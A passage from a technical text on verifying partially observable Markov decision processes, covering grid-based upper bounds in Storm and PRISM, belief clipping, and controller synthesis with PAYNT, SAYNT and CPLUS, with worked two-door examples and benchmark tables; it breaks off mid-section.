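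In the version of the two-door problem where each attempt to listen sets off an alarm with probability 0.1, M(s) is 1 whichever door is safe, because an agent that sees the safe door opens it. If the tool explores only the initial belief and cuts off after the first reading, listening has a value of 0.9 · 1 = 0.9, which becomes the bound. If the tool also explores the beliefs after one reading, opening the favoured door there succeeds with probability 0.85. A second reading agrees with the first with probability 0.745 and leads to a cut-off; otherwise it returns the agent to the initial belief. Listening again therefore has a value of 0.9 · (0.745 · 1 + 0.255 · 0.765) ≈ 0.846, so opening the door is better. The bound at the initial belief drops to 0.9 · 0.85 = 0.765, which is the exact value.

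As with the useless sensor, cut-offs alone do not help when the agent can delay without penalty. Suppose that listening is impossible, the left door is safe with probability 0.9, and the safe door changes sides with probability 0.1 each time the agent waits. Waiting lowers the probability that the left door is safe from 0.9 to 0.82, then to 0.756, and so on towards 1/2. The agent should therefore open the left door at once, which gives a value of 0.9. But M(s) is still 1 whichever door is safe, so the bound stays at 1 however far the tool explores. Bork and colleagues identify both causes of this problem: the values from the underlying MDP can be far too high in some regions of the belief space, and a cut-off cannot exploit the convergence of a belief.

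### Replacing a belief with grid beliefs

The second tool, which William Lovejoy proposed in 1991, uses the convexity of V. It fixes a finite set of beliefs, called the grid, and writes any other belief b as a mix of nearby grid beliefs g₁, …, gₖ with weights w₁, …, wₖ. By convexity, V(b) ≤ w₁ · V(g₁) + … + wₖ · V(gₖ). The inequality still holds if upper bounds replace the values at the grid beliefs.

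In the two-door problem without listening, the value at b = 1/2 is 0.5. The bound depends on which grid beliefs are available:

| Grid beliefs around b = 1/2 | Bound |
|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 1 = 1 |
| 1/4 and 3/4 | 0.5 · 0.75 + 0.5 · 0.75 = 0.75 |
| 1/2 itself | 0.5 |

With the grid beliefs 0, 1/2 and 1, the bound is exact everywhere because V is linear between neighbouring grid beliefs. For example, the belief 0.7 is 0.6 · (1/2) + 0.4 · 1, and its bound is 0.6 · 0.5 + 0.4 · 1 = 0.7. A grid therefore needs closely spaced beliefs only where the slope of V changes.

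The grid beliefs become the states of a finite MDP. When the agent takes action a in grid belief g, it receives observation z with probability Pr(z | g, a), and its belief changes to some b′, which may lie off the grid. The finite MDP instead moves to each grid belief gᵢ with probability Pr(z | g, a) · wᵢ, where b′ is the average of the grid beliefs with weights wᵢ. It is as if the agent were told after every step which grid belief applies. Bork and colleagues prove that the highest reachability probability in this MDP is at least the value of the POMDP. If the grid contains only beliefs that assign probability 1 to a single state, the agent is told the state after every step, and the finite MDP is the underlying MDP.

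The grid also solves the problem of the moving doors. With the grid beliefs 0, 1/2 and 1, waiting at 1/2 leads back to 1/2, so the finite MDP contains a loop. Ordinary MDP algorithms correctly assign no gain to staying in this loop. The bound at 1/2 is 0.5. The initial belief 0.9 is 0.8 · 1 + 0.2 · (1/2), so its bound is 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9, which is the exact value.

The calculation for the finite MDP must also be sound. Value iteration approaches the highest probability from below, so stopping it early may give a number too low to be an upper bound. Bork and colleagues therefore use optimistic value iteration, a variant that guarantees a relative error of at most 10⁻⁶.

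### What a finer grid costs

The usual grid of resolution M contains all beliefs whose probabilities are multiples of 1/M. A standard way of dividing the belief space into small triangles, or their higher-dimensional counterparts, makes it quick to find the neighbours and weights of any belief. If n states share an observation, their part of the grid has C(M + n − 1, n − 1) beliefs, the number of ways to distribute M equal shares of probability among n states. For two states, this is M + 1.

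The number of beliefs in the grid grows quickly with the resolution M. *Verification and Control of Partially Observable Probabilistic Systems* (Norman, Parker and Zou, 2017) describes the grid method that PRISM uses. In one of its examples, a robot moves on a 4 × 4 board where 15 squares look alike. The grid has 3,061 beliefs at resolution 4 and 319,771 at resolution 8, and the same formula gives about 9.7 million at resolution 12. The paper calls this growth exponential in M, but for a fixed model it is polynomial, here of degree 14.

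The bound is also weaker when many hidden states are equally likely. Every grid belief of resolution M gives some state a probability of at least 1/M, so an adversary with one guess at a secret succeeds with probability at least 1/M in the finite MDP, however many secrets there are. With a grid of resolution 12, the bound for guessing one of Mastermind's 1,296 codes is at least 1/12, or about 0.083, while the true probability of a correct guess is about 0.0008.

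Norman and colleagues warn that a higher resolution can give a worse bound. In the two-door problem without listening, resolution 2 gives the exact value 0.5 at b = 1/2. Resolution 3 has no grid belief at 1/2, and the nearest ones are 1/3 and 2/3, so the bound rises to 2/3. Resolution 4 gives 0.5 again, and resolution 5 gives 0.6. Doubling the resolution avoids this because it keeps all the old grid beliefs.

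Norman and colleagues note that nobody can predict how large the error will be at a given resolution. They also cite a proof that the grid bounds converge as the resolution grows, and apply it to reachability. But the bounds on the highest reachability probability cannot converge for every POMDP, because that would give an algorithm for approximating this probability, and no such algorithm works for all POMDPs.

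In small models, a moderate resolution is often enough. In one example, a robot starts at a random place in a maze of 14 locations and sees only the walls around it. The goal is to find the minimum average number of moves it needs to reach a target. Because this is a minimum, the grid gives a lower bound, and a policy that the tool constructs gives an upper bound.

| Resolution | Grid beliefs | Lower bound | Upper bound |
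|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34 | 4.38 | none |
| 3 | 74 | 4.87 | 5.31 |
| 4 | 150 | 4.88 | 5.31 |
| 5 | 283 | 5.07 | 5.31 |
| 6 | 501 | 5.31 | 5.31 |

The constructed policy was already optimal at resolution 3, but only the grid of resolution 6 proved it.

### The refinement loop

Bork and colleagues combine cut-offs with a grid that becomes finer only where this is likely to improve the bound. The loop they built into Storm in 2020 works as follows for a maximum probability, with their default settings.

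1. **Prepare.** An MDP check provides the upper bound U(b) = Σₛ b(s) · M(s) for every belief. A few guessed observation-based policies provide lower bounds. The grid starts with resolution 3 for every observation.
2. **Explore.** The program starts from the initial belief and visits the reachable grid beliefs in order of their distance from it. For each action it computes the successor beliefs and replaces them with their grid neighbours. It explores a belief further only if the relative gap between its upper and lower bounds exceeds 0.1, a limit that falls to a quarter of its size after each round. From the second round on, it also skips beliefs that no nearly optimal policy of the previous round reaches, and it limits the number of beliefs it explores.
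3. **Cut off.** Each belief that the program does not explore gets a transition to the target with probability U(b) and one to a dead end with probability 1 − U(b).
4. **Model-check.** The highest reachability probability of the finite MDP is a new upper bound. If it is at or below the threshold, the program stops and the proof is complete.
5. **Refine the grid.** The program scores each observation by how well the grid fits the beliefs that occur with it. If a belief has n possible states and its largest grid weight is w, its score is (n · w − 1)/(n − 1). This is 1 for a belief on the grid and 0 for one that needs n grid beliefs in equal parts. The worst belief determines the score of the observation, and observations with a relatively coarse grid get a lower score. The program doubles the resolution for every observation with a score of at most 0.1. This limit rises towards 1 in later rounds,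 so every observation that needs a finer grid eventually gets one.
6. **Reconnect successors.** The existing transitions still lead to the old neighbours. In the next round, the program recomputes them where the grid has changed and a nearly optimal policy uses the action. It keeps the other transitions and continues with step 2.

In the two-door problem without listening, the belief 1/2 lies midway between the grid beliefs 1/3 and 2/3 at resolution 3, so the bound is 2/3. Both weights are 0.5, which gives the score (2 · 0.5 − 1)/(2 − 1) = 0. The program then doubles the resolution to 6, which adds 3/6 = 1/2 to the grid, and the bound falls to the exact value. If the problem models the vault and the owner accepts an entry probability of up to 0.6, the second round proves that the vault passes.

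Each round produces a sound bound, so a user can stop the loop at any time and keep the lowest bound so far.

### How tight the bounds are

In 2020, Bork and colleagues tested the method on the models of Norman and colleagues, variants of them, and three new families of planning tasks. Each run had at most one hour and 32 GB of memory. The table gives results for three kinds of model:

- In Refuel, a robot that cannot see its own position tries to reach a target without hitting obstacles or running out of energy.
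- In the non-repudiation protocol, a dishonest recipient tries to stop at the right moment, which depends on a secret number from 1 to 8.
- In the dining cryptographers protocol, one participant tries to work out which of the others paid for dinner.

| Model | States | Best policy found, or exact value | Underlying MDP | Resolution 4 | Resolution 12 | Refinement, up to 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
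| Refuel, small | 208 | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Refuel, medium | 470 | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.76 | out of memory | 0.58 |
| Refuel, large | 892 | 0.43 | 1.0 | 0.83 | out of memory | 0.87 |
| Non-repudiation | 125 | 0.125 (exact) | 1 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.125 |
| 4 cryptographers | 1,972 | 0.33 (exact) | 1 | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 6 cryptographers | about 70,000 | 0.2 (exact) | 1 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.94 |

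A designer can use an upper bound to judge how much a policy could still improve. For the medium Refuel model, the underlying MDP gives an upper bound of 99% on the probability of reaching the target. The coarse grid lowers this bound to 76% after 7 seconds, and the refinement loop lowers it to 58%. The best policy that Storm found in a separate 60-second search reaches the target 45% of the time, so a better one could add at most 13 percentage points. The loop ran out of memory after three rounds. Point-based methods have since found tighter bounds on some of these models.

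Refinement does not always beat a fixed grid. It found the exact value for the small Refuel model, but for the large one and for the model with six cryptographers, its bounds were worse than those from a fixed grid with a well-chosen resolution. Refinement's advantage is that the user does not have to know a good resolution beforehand.

On the same models, Storm was often far faster than the earlier method in PRISM. For the four cryptographers at resolution 4, both tools computed a bound of 0.79, but PRISM took 20 seconds and Storm took less than one. PRISM used about 50,000 grid beliefs and Storm used 5,126, because Storm creates a grid belief only when the exploration reaches it. On a wireless network model with about 20,000 states, PRISM took 503 seconds and Storm about two. At resolution 12, PRISM ran out of time on this model, while Storm finished in about four seconds. Bork and colleagues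 attribute the difference mostly to creating grid beliefs only as needed and to better engineering. Cut-offs made no noticeable difference with a fixed grid, but they were essential to the refinement loop on some models.

For the four cryptographers, the finer grid also made the finite MDP smaller. Storm needed only 464 grid beliefs at resolution 12, probably because fair coins and three equally likely payers produce beliefs whose probabilities are often multiples of 1/12. Such beliefs are already on the grid, whereas a belief off the grid branches into several grid beliefs. When the probabilities in a model are simple fractions, a common multiple of their denominators is a good resolution to try.

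### How failure shows

The method may fail to give a useful answer, either because the bound remains close to the value of the underlying MDP or because the program runs out of memory before the bound has fallen far enough. In both cases, every bound the program has reported is still valid.

With six cryptographers, the upper bound barely improved. The true probability is 0.2 and the underlying MDP gives a bound of 1, but after four rounds of the loop and about seven million grid beliefs, the bound had fallen only to 0.94. Norman and colleagues had the same difficulty with this protocol and suspected that the large number of hidden values was the cause. In their version with six cryptographers, up to 85 states share the same observation.

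An upper bound close to the MDP's value can still be nearly tight. In one of the planning tasks, a drone must reach a target without hitting a moving obstacle that it sees only at close range. The MDP gives an upper bound of 0.98 and the grid gives 0.97. Storm also found a policy that achieves 0.96, so the grid's bound is close to the true value. Only a lower bound like this one can distinguish the drone example from that of the cryptographers.

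Before using a grid, it is worth checking whether the agent can reach only finitely many beliefs, as with the six cryptographers. There, Storm built the whole belief MDP, with about 20,000 beliefs, and computed the exact answer in 8.5 seconds. Bork and colleagues found that models with finitely many reachable beliefs are quite common, and that the number of states is a poor guide to how hard a POMDP is to verify. Several models with thousands of states were easy, while analysing a board with 17 states at resolution 12 took Storm more than four minutes and required about three million grid beliefs.

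Storing beliefs and finding their neighbours takes most of the time and memory, while checking the finite MDP takes relatively little. In the 2023 tool comparison by Andriushchenko and colleagues, Storm ran out of memory on a Refuel model at every resolution above 5. PRISM ran out of time or memory above resolution 11 on a 4 × 4 board where moves sometimes fail. PRISM's bound on that board at resolution 3 was unusually good for such a coarse grid, another sign that the fit between the grid and the beliefs matters as much as the resolution.

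### Running the analysis in Storm and PRISM

Storm now offers this analysis through its Python interface. Volk and colleagues demonstrate it in their 2026 tutorial on the orchard game, in which players may or may not see how much fruit is left. The user proceeds in four steps:

1. Describe the game as an MDP and assign an observation to every state. The model has only 546 observations. Actions need names, because the agent must be able to make the same choice in states that look alike.
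2. State the property. `Pmax=? [F "PlayersWon"]` asks for the highest probability of ever reaching a state with the label "PlayersWon".
3. Run the ordinary check with the option `force_fully_observable=True`, which ignores the observations and returns the value of the underlying MDP.
4. Pass the POMDP and the exploration settings to `BeliefExplorationModelCheckerDouble` and call its `check` function. The result contains a `lower_bound` and an `upper_bound`.

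The fourth step is separate because Storm has no standard method that returns a single answer for a POMDP. If the upper bound is at or below the threshold, every policy meets the requirement. If the lower bound is above the threshold, some policy violates the requirement. If the threshold lies between the bounds, the user can allow a larger exploration or a finer grid. The orchard game doesn't need either, because the reachable part of its belief MDP is simple enough.

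PRISM reads POMDPs from a text file that begins with the word `pomdp`. The modeller lists the visible variables between `observables` and `endobservables`, and all other variables remain hidden. For the two-door problem, the list would contain the latest reading and the outcome of opening a door, but not the variable that records which door is safe. The user sets the resolution of the grid, and PRISM returns both bounds and a policy. Storm accepts models in the same language, can use a different resolution for each observation, and computes the upper and lower bounds independently.

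### Merging states instead of beliefs

*Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for POMDPs* (Zhang, Wu and Lin, 2017) simplifies the POMDP itself rather than its beliefs. The method proves that the probability of a bad event within a fixed number of steps stays below a threshold. It begins by merging all states that have the same observation and the same labels. The probability of moving from one group to another is set to the highest probability that any state in the first group has of moving to the second. The probabilities of leaving a group may then add up to more than 1, but the merged model never underestimates the probability of the bad event.

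If the merged model meets the requirement, so does the original. If it does not, the algorithm extracts a counterexample, a set of paths to the bad event whose total probability exceeds the threshold. If the total probability of the corresponding paths in the original model also exceeds the threshold, the original violates the requirement. Otherwise the merging caused the apparent violation, so the algorithm splits a group where the merged probabilities were too high and checks the new model. In the worst case, the splitting recovers the original model, so the algorithm always ends with a correct answer.

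The paper's example is a POMDP with 23 states and the requirement that the probability of failure within 20 steps stays below 0.45. The first merged model has four states. One of its groups contains a state from which the next step fails with probability 0.5 and others from which it fails with probability 0.25. The merged model assigns 0.5 to the whole group, so two paths to failure have a total probability of 0.25 + 0.475 · 0.5 = 0.4875, which exceeds the limit. In the original model, the same paths have a total probability of only 0.25 + 0.475 · 0.25 ≈ 0.369, so the algorithm separates the more dangerous state from the others. It makes a second split for the same reason. The third counterexample also occurs in the original POMDP, so a model with six states is enough to show that the POMDP violates the requirement.

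This approach can help when many states behave almost alike, and its counterexamples show a designer how the bad event happens. However, the merged model is still partially observable, so checking it means solving a smaller POMDP. Zhang and colleagues limited the method to a fixed number of steps and tested it only on this example. Grid methods cover reachability without a time limit and have been tested far more, so they are the better first choice for the questions in this section.

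## Finding policies with a guaranteed value

The probability with which any observation-based policy reaches the target is a sound lower bound on the value, which here again means the highest reachability probability. (For the lowest reachability probability, any policy gives an upper bound.) A designer can also use the policy as a controller, so searching for lower bounds and searching for controllers are the same task.

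### Why grids do not work from below

The probability that a fixed policy reaches the target is linear in the belief, so its graph is a straight line. This line never lies above the graph of the value V. In the two-door problem without listening, the line for the policy "open the left door" coincides with the graph of V(b) = max(b, 1 − b) from b = 1/2 to b = 1 and lies below it elsewhere.

A grid method interpolates the value function V between grid beliefs. Because V is convex, the result can be too high even if the values at the grid beliefs are exact. Using lower bounds at the grid beliefs therefore does not guarantee a lower bound elsewhere.

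### Cutting off exploration with a known policy

Bork, Katoen and Quatmann (2022), in *Under-Approximating Expected Total Rewards in POMDPs*, obtain lower bounds by exploring part of the belief MDP and using a fixed observation-based policy for the rest. They compute the probability p(s) that this policy reaches the target from each state s. At a cut-off, where exploration stops at a belief b, they assign b the value Σₛ b(s) · p(s) instead of an upper bound. The highest probability of reaching the target in the resulting finite MDP is a sound lower bound. An agent can achieve it by following the best policy of the finite MDP and switching to the fixed policy at a cut-off.

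In the two-door problem, the bound depends on the fixed policies available and on how many beliefs the program explores. If the program explores beliefs where either door leads by at most one reading, it cuts off at a lead of two. With "open the left door" as the only fixed policy, a cut-off has value 0.970 if the left door leads and 0.030 if the right door leads. The agent's best strategy in the finite MDP is then to open the right door as soon as that door leads by one, which gives a bound of 0.901. If the program also has the policy "open the right door" and uses the better of the two at each cut-off, the bound rises to 0.970. Exploring leads of two as well, and cutting off at three, raises it to 0.995.

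Storm derives its fixed policies from the optimal values of the underlying MDP and keeps them memoryless so that they are quick to evaluate. But a memoryless policy can be far from optimal, and the bound then improves only as Storm explores more beliefs.

### Belief clipping

Belief clipping, the paper's other technique, replaces a belief b with a similar belief b′ that the program explores further. Suppose that b, b′ and b″ have the same observation and that

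b = (1 − Δ) · b′ + Δ · b″

for some Δ between 0 and 1. Let pσ(b) be the probability that policy σ reaches the target from b. This probability is linear in the belief and never negative, so

pσ(b) = (1 − Δ) · pσ(b′) + Δ · pσ(b″) ≥ (1 − Δ) · pσ(b′).

The value V(b) is at least pσ(b) for every policy σ. If we choose policies whose probability from b′ comes ever closer to V(b′), we get

V(b) ≥ (1 − Δ) · V(b′).

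The agent acts as if its belief were b′, and the bound counts the remaining probability Δ as failure. In the finite MDP, b therefore has a transition to b′ with probability 1 − Δ and one to a dead end with probability Δ. If some states in b″ lead to the target with positive probability whatever the agent does, the program can add the corresponding share to the bound.

The program uses the smallest possible Δ to lose as little value as possible. No state may have more probability in (1 − Δ) · b′ than in b, so the largest possible 1 − Δ is the smallest ratio b(s)/b′(s) over the states possible under b′. In the version of the two-door problem where the safe door may change sides while the agent waits, the belief in the left door falls from 0.9 towards 1/2 and is 0.509 after 17 waits. Clipping it to 1/2 gives 1 − Δ = 0.491/0.5 = 0.982. If a variant of the problem had a plan with a lower bound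 of 0.9 at 1/2, the belief 0.509 would get a bound of 0.982 · 0.9 ≈ 0.884 without the program exploring from it. Clipping is of little use between dissimilar beliefs. For example, clipping 0.970 to 1/2 gives 1 − Δ = 0.030/0.5 = 0.06.

Bork and colleagues take the candidates for b′ from a grid and solve an optimisation problem to find the one with the smallest Δ. Clipping is slow because they have to solve such a problem for every belief where the exploration stops.

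In experiments from 2022, with a limit of two hours and 64 GB per run, cut-offs alone gave good bounds within a second on several models. For the small Refuel model, Storm proved a lower bound of 0.67 in under a second, close to the upper bound of 0.69, while PRISM took 4,625 seconds to reach the same lower bound. For the medium Refuel model, the lower bound was 0.45 and the upper bound 0.51. Most of the lower bounds were within 10% of the upper bound. Cut-offs did worse at minimising expected cost in a wireless network model, where Storm's policy had a cost of 11.9 and PRISM found one with a cost of 6.79.

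Clipping reduced the expected cost from 38 to 20 for a rover that has to collect a valuable rock. This is optimal because a lower bound was also 20, but it took 230 seconds. On most of the other models, clipping added little or ran out of time, and the paper concludes that it generally does not improve on plain cut-offs. *Search and Explore* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2023) later found that clipping was useful on only one of its models, the same rover, and that replacing Storm's simple cut-off policies with better ones helped more.

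### Finite-state controllers

A finite-state controller is a policy with a finite number of memory states, called nodes. It has an initial node and two functions. The action function γ(n, z) gives the action to take in node n after observation z. The update function δ(n, z, z′) gives the next node, where z′ is the observation that follows the action. A controller with one node is a memoryless policy.

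Combining a controller with a POMDP gives a Markov chain, a process in which chance alone determines the next state. Its states are pairs (s, n) of a POMDP state and a node. If O(s) is the observation in state s, the chain moves from (s, n) to (s′, n′) with probability P(s, γ(n, O(s)), s′) when n′ = δ(n, O(s), O(s′)), and with probability 0 otherwise. The number of states in the chain is the number of POMDP states times the number of nodes. A model checker finds the chain's reachability probability in polynomial time by solving one linear equation per state. A given controller is therefore easy to check, even though no algorithm can find the best policy in general.

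In the two-door problem, a controller can use its nodes to store the lead and open a door when the lead reaches k. It needs 2k − 1 nodes, for the leads from −(k − 1) to k − 1, because the action function sees the newest reading as well. Suppose the left door is safe, and let xᵢ be the probability of success when the left door leads by i. Then

xᵢ = 0.85 · xᵢ₊₁ + 0.15 · xᵢ₋₁, with xₖ = 1 and x₋ₖ = 0.

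The solution at the start is x₀ = 1/(1 + (3/17)ᵏ), which agrees with the earlier calculation from beliefs, and by symmetry it is the same if the right door is safe. One node is enough for a probability of 0.85, three nodes for 0.970 and five for 0.995, but no finite number gives 1. The rescue robot, which needs 0.99, can use the five-node controller, and the equations prove that it meets the requirement.

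Controllers are also easier to run than policies based on beliefs, because the agent looks up its next node in a table instead of updating probabilities. *Explainable Representation of Finite-Memory Policies for POMDPs* (Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) makes controllers easier to read by turning parts of the table into decision trees without changing the controller's value.

### Parameter synthesis

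Once the number of nodes is fixed, one can search for the best two functions. Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2017), in *Permissive Finite-State Controllers of POMDPs using Parameter Synthesis*, do this for controllers that may choose actions and nodes at random, with the probabilities of these choices left as parameters. Suppose the controller picks an action with probability p, the action leads to a certain state with probability 0.6, and the controller then stays in its node with probability q. The combined transition has probability 0.6 · p · q. States with the same observation share their parameters, so the policy cannot use hidden information.

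The result is a single parametric Markov chain that represents every controller with the given number of nodes. Junges and colleagues prove that each valid choice of parameter values corresponds to a controller and vice versa. Existing tools for parametric Markov chains can therefore search for values that meet the requirement.

Take a one-node controller for the two-door problem that treats both doors alike. After each reading, it opens the door the reading points to with probability p, opens the other door with probability q, and otherwise listens again. If p + q is above 0, it succeeds with probability

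(0.85 · p + 0.15 · q)/(p + q).

The probability of success is largest when q = 0, where it equals 0.85 for every positive p. If p and q are both 0, the agent listens forever and never succeeds. Random choices do not help here, but in other models they can replace some memory.

Realistic models have far more parameters, and their number can grow with the square of the number of nodes. The optimisation problems are also not convex, so a search may stop at a local optimum. Finding the best randomised controller of a given size is complete for the existential theory of the reals, a class of problems about polynomial equations and inequalities that is at least as hard as NP. Zvizdenco, Bosquetti and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Observation-aware Planning in Uncertain Domains*, have since applied the technique to choosing which sensors an agent needs, and solve earlier test problems about a thousand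 times faster than before.

### Inductive synthesis with PAYNT

The tool PAYNT searches for controllers without random choices. For a fixed number of nodes there are finitely many of these, but too many to try one by one, and finding the best one is NP-complete. Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2022), in *Inductive Synthesis of Finite-State Controllers for POMDPs*, describe a maze with four actions and six observations. A controller with two nodes chooses one of eight pairs of action and next node for each of the 12 combinations of node and observation, so there are 8¹², or about 69 billion, candidates.

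PAYNT therefore evaluates whole families of controllers at once:

1. **Relax the family.** PAYNT builds an MDP that allows the agent to follow a different controller from the family at every state. The highest reachability probability of this MDP is an upper bound for all controllers in the family.
2. **Discard or accept.** If the bound is no better than the best controller so far, PAYNT discards the whole family. If the best policy of the MDP makes the same choice wherever the node and the observation are the same, it is a real controller and the best in the family.
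3. **Split.** Otherwise, the policy makes different choices in states that a controller cannot tell apart. PAYNT selects the situation where this matters most and splits the family according to the choice made there. In the maze, for example, the best policy goes right in one state and left in another that looks the same. PAYNT puts controllers that go right in one family, those that go left in another and the remaining ones in a third.
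4. **Add memory.** When it has searched all families, PAYNT adds a node for an observation where the relaxed policy still made conflicting choices, and starts again.

PAYNT can also test individual controllers. If one fails, the tool looks for a small part of the controller's Markov chain that is enough to show the failure, and discards every controller that makes the same choices in that part.

In the maze, no memoryless controller without random choices is guaranteed to reach the exit. PAYNT adds memory for one observation and then for another, and in the third round it finds a controller that takes 7.17 steps on average. If PAYNT searches a family completely, it proves that no controller in the family is better than the one it found. By default it skips options that look unpromising, which is much faster on large models but comes without this guarantee.

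*Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (2025) continues this line of work, combining a logic solver, which generates candidate choices, with a probabilistic model checker, which evaluates them.

### SAYNT: controllers and beliefs improve each other

PAYNT and Storm's belief exploration have difficulty with different models. In one small example from *Search and Explore*, the best policy always takes the same action and reaches its target in 4 steps on average. PAYNT finds this policy in under a second. Storm explores 1,000 beliefs of the infinite belief MDP and finds a policy that needs about 4.1 steps. Another example has only nine reachable beliefs, so Storm solves it immediately. The best controller for that example needs three nodes, so PAYNT has to search some 20 billion candidates, which takes 545 model-checking runs.

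Andriushchenko and colleagues combine the two tools in a loop called SAYNT:

1. PAYNT searches for controllers for 60 seconds.
2. Storm explores beliefs for 10 seconds and uses PAYNT's best controller at the cut-offs. The controller may start in any of its nodes there, so Storm uses the node with the highest probability of success from the current belief.
3. Storm turns its policy into a controller with one node for each explored belief. At a cut-off, this controller switches to PAYNT's controller in the chosen node.
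4. If Storm's controller is better than PAYNT's, PAYNT first considers only the actions that Storm's policy uses. If Storm's policy takes three different actions after the same observation, PAYNT allows three nodes for that observation. The loop then returns to step 1.

The user can stop at any time and take the best controller so far. The benefit is clearest on a model built for the paper from parts that are hard for each tool. Storm alone found a policy with an expected 18,870 steps, and PAYNT found one with 8,223. Storm reached 6,471 when it used PAYNT's controller at its cut-offs. The full loop reached the optimal value of 4,805.

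The 2023 experiments also showed gains on more conventional models. For a large drone model with about 13,000 states, Storm alone took 101 seconds to find a policy that succeeds with probability 0.68. PAYNT took 28 seconds to find a controller that achieves 0.90, and Storm then used this controller at the cut-offs to reach 0.96 in another three seconds. For a Refuel model with 6,834 states, PAYNT alone stayed below 0.01, but it reached 0.19 after one second of belief exploration had identified which actions to try. The improvement over the better of the two tools used alone ranged from negligible to more than 40%, and SAYNT used a quarter to a third of Storm's memory.

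SAYNT returns two controllers, one from Storm and one from PAYNT, and PAYNT's is usually much smaller. In a model of a robot in a hallway, Storm's controller takes 12.55 steps on average and has about 2,000 table entries, while PAYNT's takes 15.46 steps and has 86 entries. A designer who has little memory available or wants to inspect the controller by hand may prefer the smaller one.

### Learning controllers from sampled actions

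PAYNT becomes slow when a task requires many nodes. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) presents CPLUS, which learns a controller from a planner instead of searching through all controllers of a given size. The planner picks actions by sampling possible futures. Such planners can handle large models but do not guarantee the quality of their choices, so CPLUS uses a model checker to provide the guarantee.

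The method is based on L*, Dana Angluin's algorithm for learning a finite automaton by querying its behaviour. CPLUS runs the planner DESPOT on various histories and records the chosen actions in a table. It groups histories after which the planner chose the same actions for the same continuations, and each group becomes a node of the controller. Storm then checks whether the controller meets the requirement. If it does, CPLUS returns it. If not, Storm produces a set of runs that show the failure, and CPLUS searches them for a history where the controller and the planner choose different actions. If it finds one, it adds the information to the table and builds a new controller. Otherwise, it stops without returning a controller.

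In the paper's example, a robot on a board four squares wide has to stay away from bad squares and from the edge with probability above 0.7. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9, and otherwise the robot stays where it is. The first controller has one node and, after the initial observation, always moves the robot right. Four successful moves take the robot off the board with probability 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66, so the controller fails the check. The next controller has four nodes. It moves the robot right three times, then back and forth between two safe squares, and the robot stays safe with probability 0.9³ = 0.729.

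Chakraborty and colleagues also prove that if any policy stays safe forever with probability above a threshold, some finite-state controller does too. Such a policy must reach, with probability above the threshold and within some number of steps, beliefs from which the agent can stay safe with certainty. A controller can imitate the policy for that many steps and then switch to a policy that is certain to stay safe, which needs only finite memory. CPLUS is guaranteed to find a controller if the planner follows a policy with finite memory that meets the requirement by some margin. Nobody can check this condition in advance, but any controller CPLUS returns is correct even if the condition fails.

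The table shows some of the results, with a 600-second time limit for CPLUS and PAYNT. In the corridor, a robot that cannot see its position must move right 50 times and then down. In the card game, the agent draws cards at random from a small deck and must guess which card is missing or occurs twice. On the boards, a robot that cannot tell safe squares apart must avoid holes forever.

| Task | Required probability | CPLUS with DESPOT | PAYNT | Best probability found by Storm |
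|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.99 | 53 nodes, 139 s | no result | 1.00 |
| Missing card, five cards | 0.5 | 118 nodes, 45 s | no result | 0.85 |
| Duplicate card, four cards | 0.5 | 356 nodes, 225 s | no result | 0.56 |
| Duplicate card, five cards | 0.5 | no result | no result | 0.51 |
| Five boards, 20 × 20 squares | 0.5 | solved none | solved four, 0.01 s each | 0 |

CPLUS does better than PAYNT when a task needs a controller with many nodes, but PAYNT is far faster when one or two nodes are enough. Storm did well on the card game and the corridor but found no useful policy for the boards, even after exploring millions of beliefs. Its simple cut-off policies eventually fall into a hole there, so every cut-off counts as a failure. CPLUS can use Storm's policy instead of DESPOT as its source of actions. For the missing-card game with five cards, this gave a controller with 47 nodes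 in 16 seconds, whereas Storm's policy distinguishes 919 beliefs.

CPLUS has difficulty with models that have many observations, because its table needs entries for all of them. It also cannot directly handle reachability without a time limit, so in the corridor example the robot had to arrive within 100 steps. A controller that meets this stricter requirement also meets the original one, but the search can miss controllers that take longer.

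### The unknown distance to the best policy

One policy's guaranteed probability is not enough to determine how much better another policy could be. For the large Refuel model, SAYNT's best controller succeeds with probability 0.24, while the upper bound from a grid is 0.99. The best possible policy might be barely better than SAYNT's, or it might succeed about four times as often. An exhaustive search of a family of controllers can identify the best one only within that family. *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (2026) points out that no algorithm can determine in general how much memory a task requires.

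A controller with too little memory can earn much less reward than an optimal one. Kutay, Eryilmaz and Shroff (2026), in *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs*, prove lower bounds on the discounted reward that any controller with B bits of memory must lose. In their example, an agent earns 1 at each step for naming the position of an object that moves around a circle. Its sensor reports either the position or only the latest movement, so the agent has to remember where the object was. With 16 positions, equal chances of each kind of report and a discount factor of 0.95, an agent with enough memory earns a discounted total of 20. The best controller with three bits, or eight nodes, loses 4.75 of this. In general, calculating such a bound requires the optimal values, which a designer usually does not know.

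The distance to the best policy may not matter for a controller that already meets its requirement, but it does matter for an adversary. Suppose the owner of the vault wants to keep the probability of entry within the limit of 0.9 and considers only intruders without memory. A complete search finds that the best of them enters with probability 0.85, so the vault seems to pass. But an intruder who uses three nodes to keep track of the lead enters with probability 0.970. The designer builds the controller and can therefore limit its memory, but cannot limit an intruder's.

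## Bounding the answer from both sides with point-based methods

Point-based methods compute both a lower and an upper bound on the value. They improve the bounds at selected beliefs that the agent can reach, extend each improvement to other beliefs, and use the gap between the bounds to choose which beliefs to update next. Planning researchers developed these methods for discounted rewards, and the methods' main guarantees depend on discounting.

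### Lower bounds from vectors

The probability that a fixed plan reaches the target is linear in the belief, so one number per state is enough to describe it. These numbers form an alpha-vector α, where α(s) is the probability that the plan succeeds from state s. From belief b, the plan succeeds with probability α · b = Σₛ α(s) · b(s). Given a finite set Γ of such vectors, the agent can follow whichever plan is best at its current belief, so the largest product α · b is a sound lower bound L(b) on the maximum probability of reaching the target.

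In the two-door problem, each vector has two numbers, one for each position of the safe door. The plan "open the left door" has the vector (1, 0), and "open the right door" has (0, 1). At the initial belief of 1/2, both give 0.5.

A backup at a belief b builds a better plan out of the existing ones:

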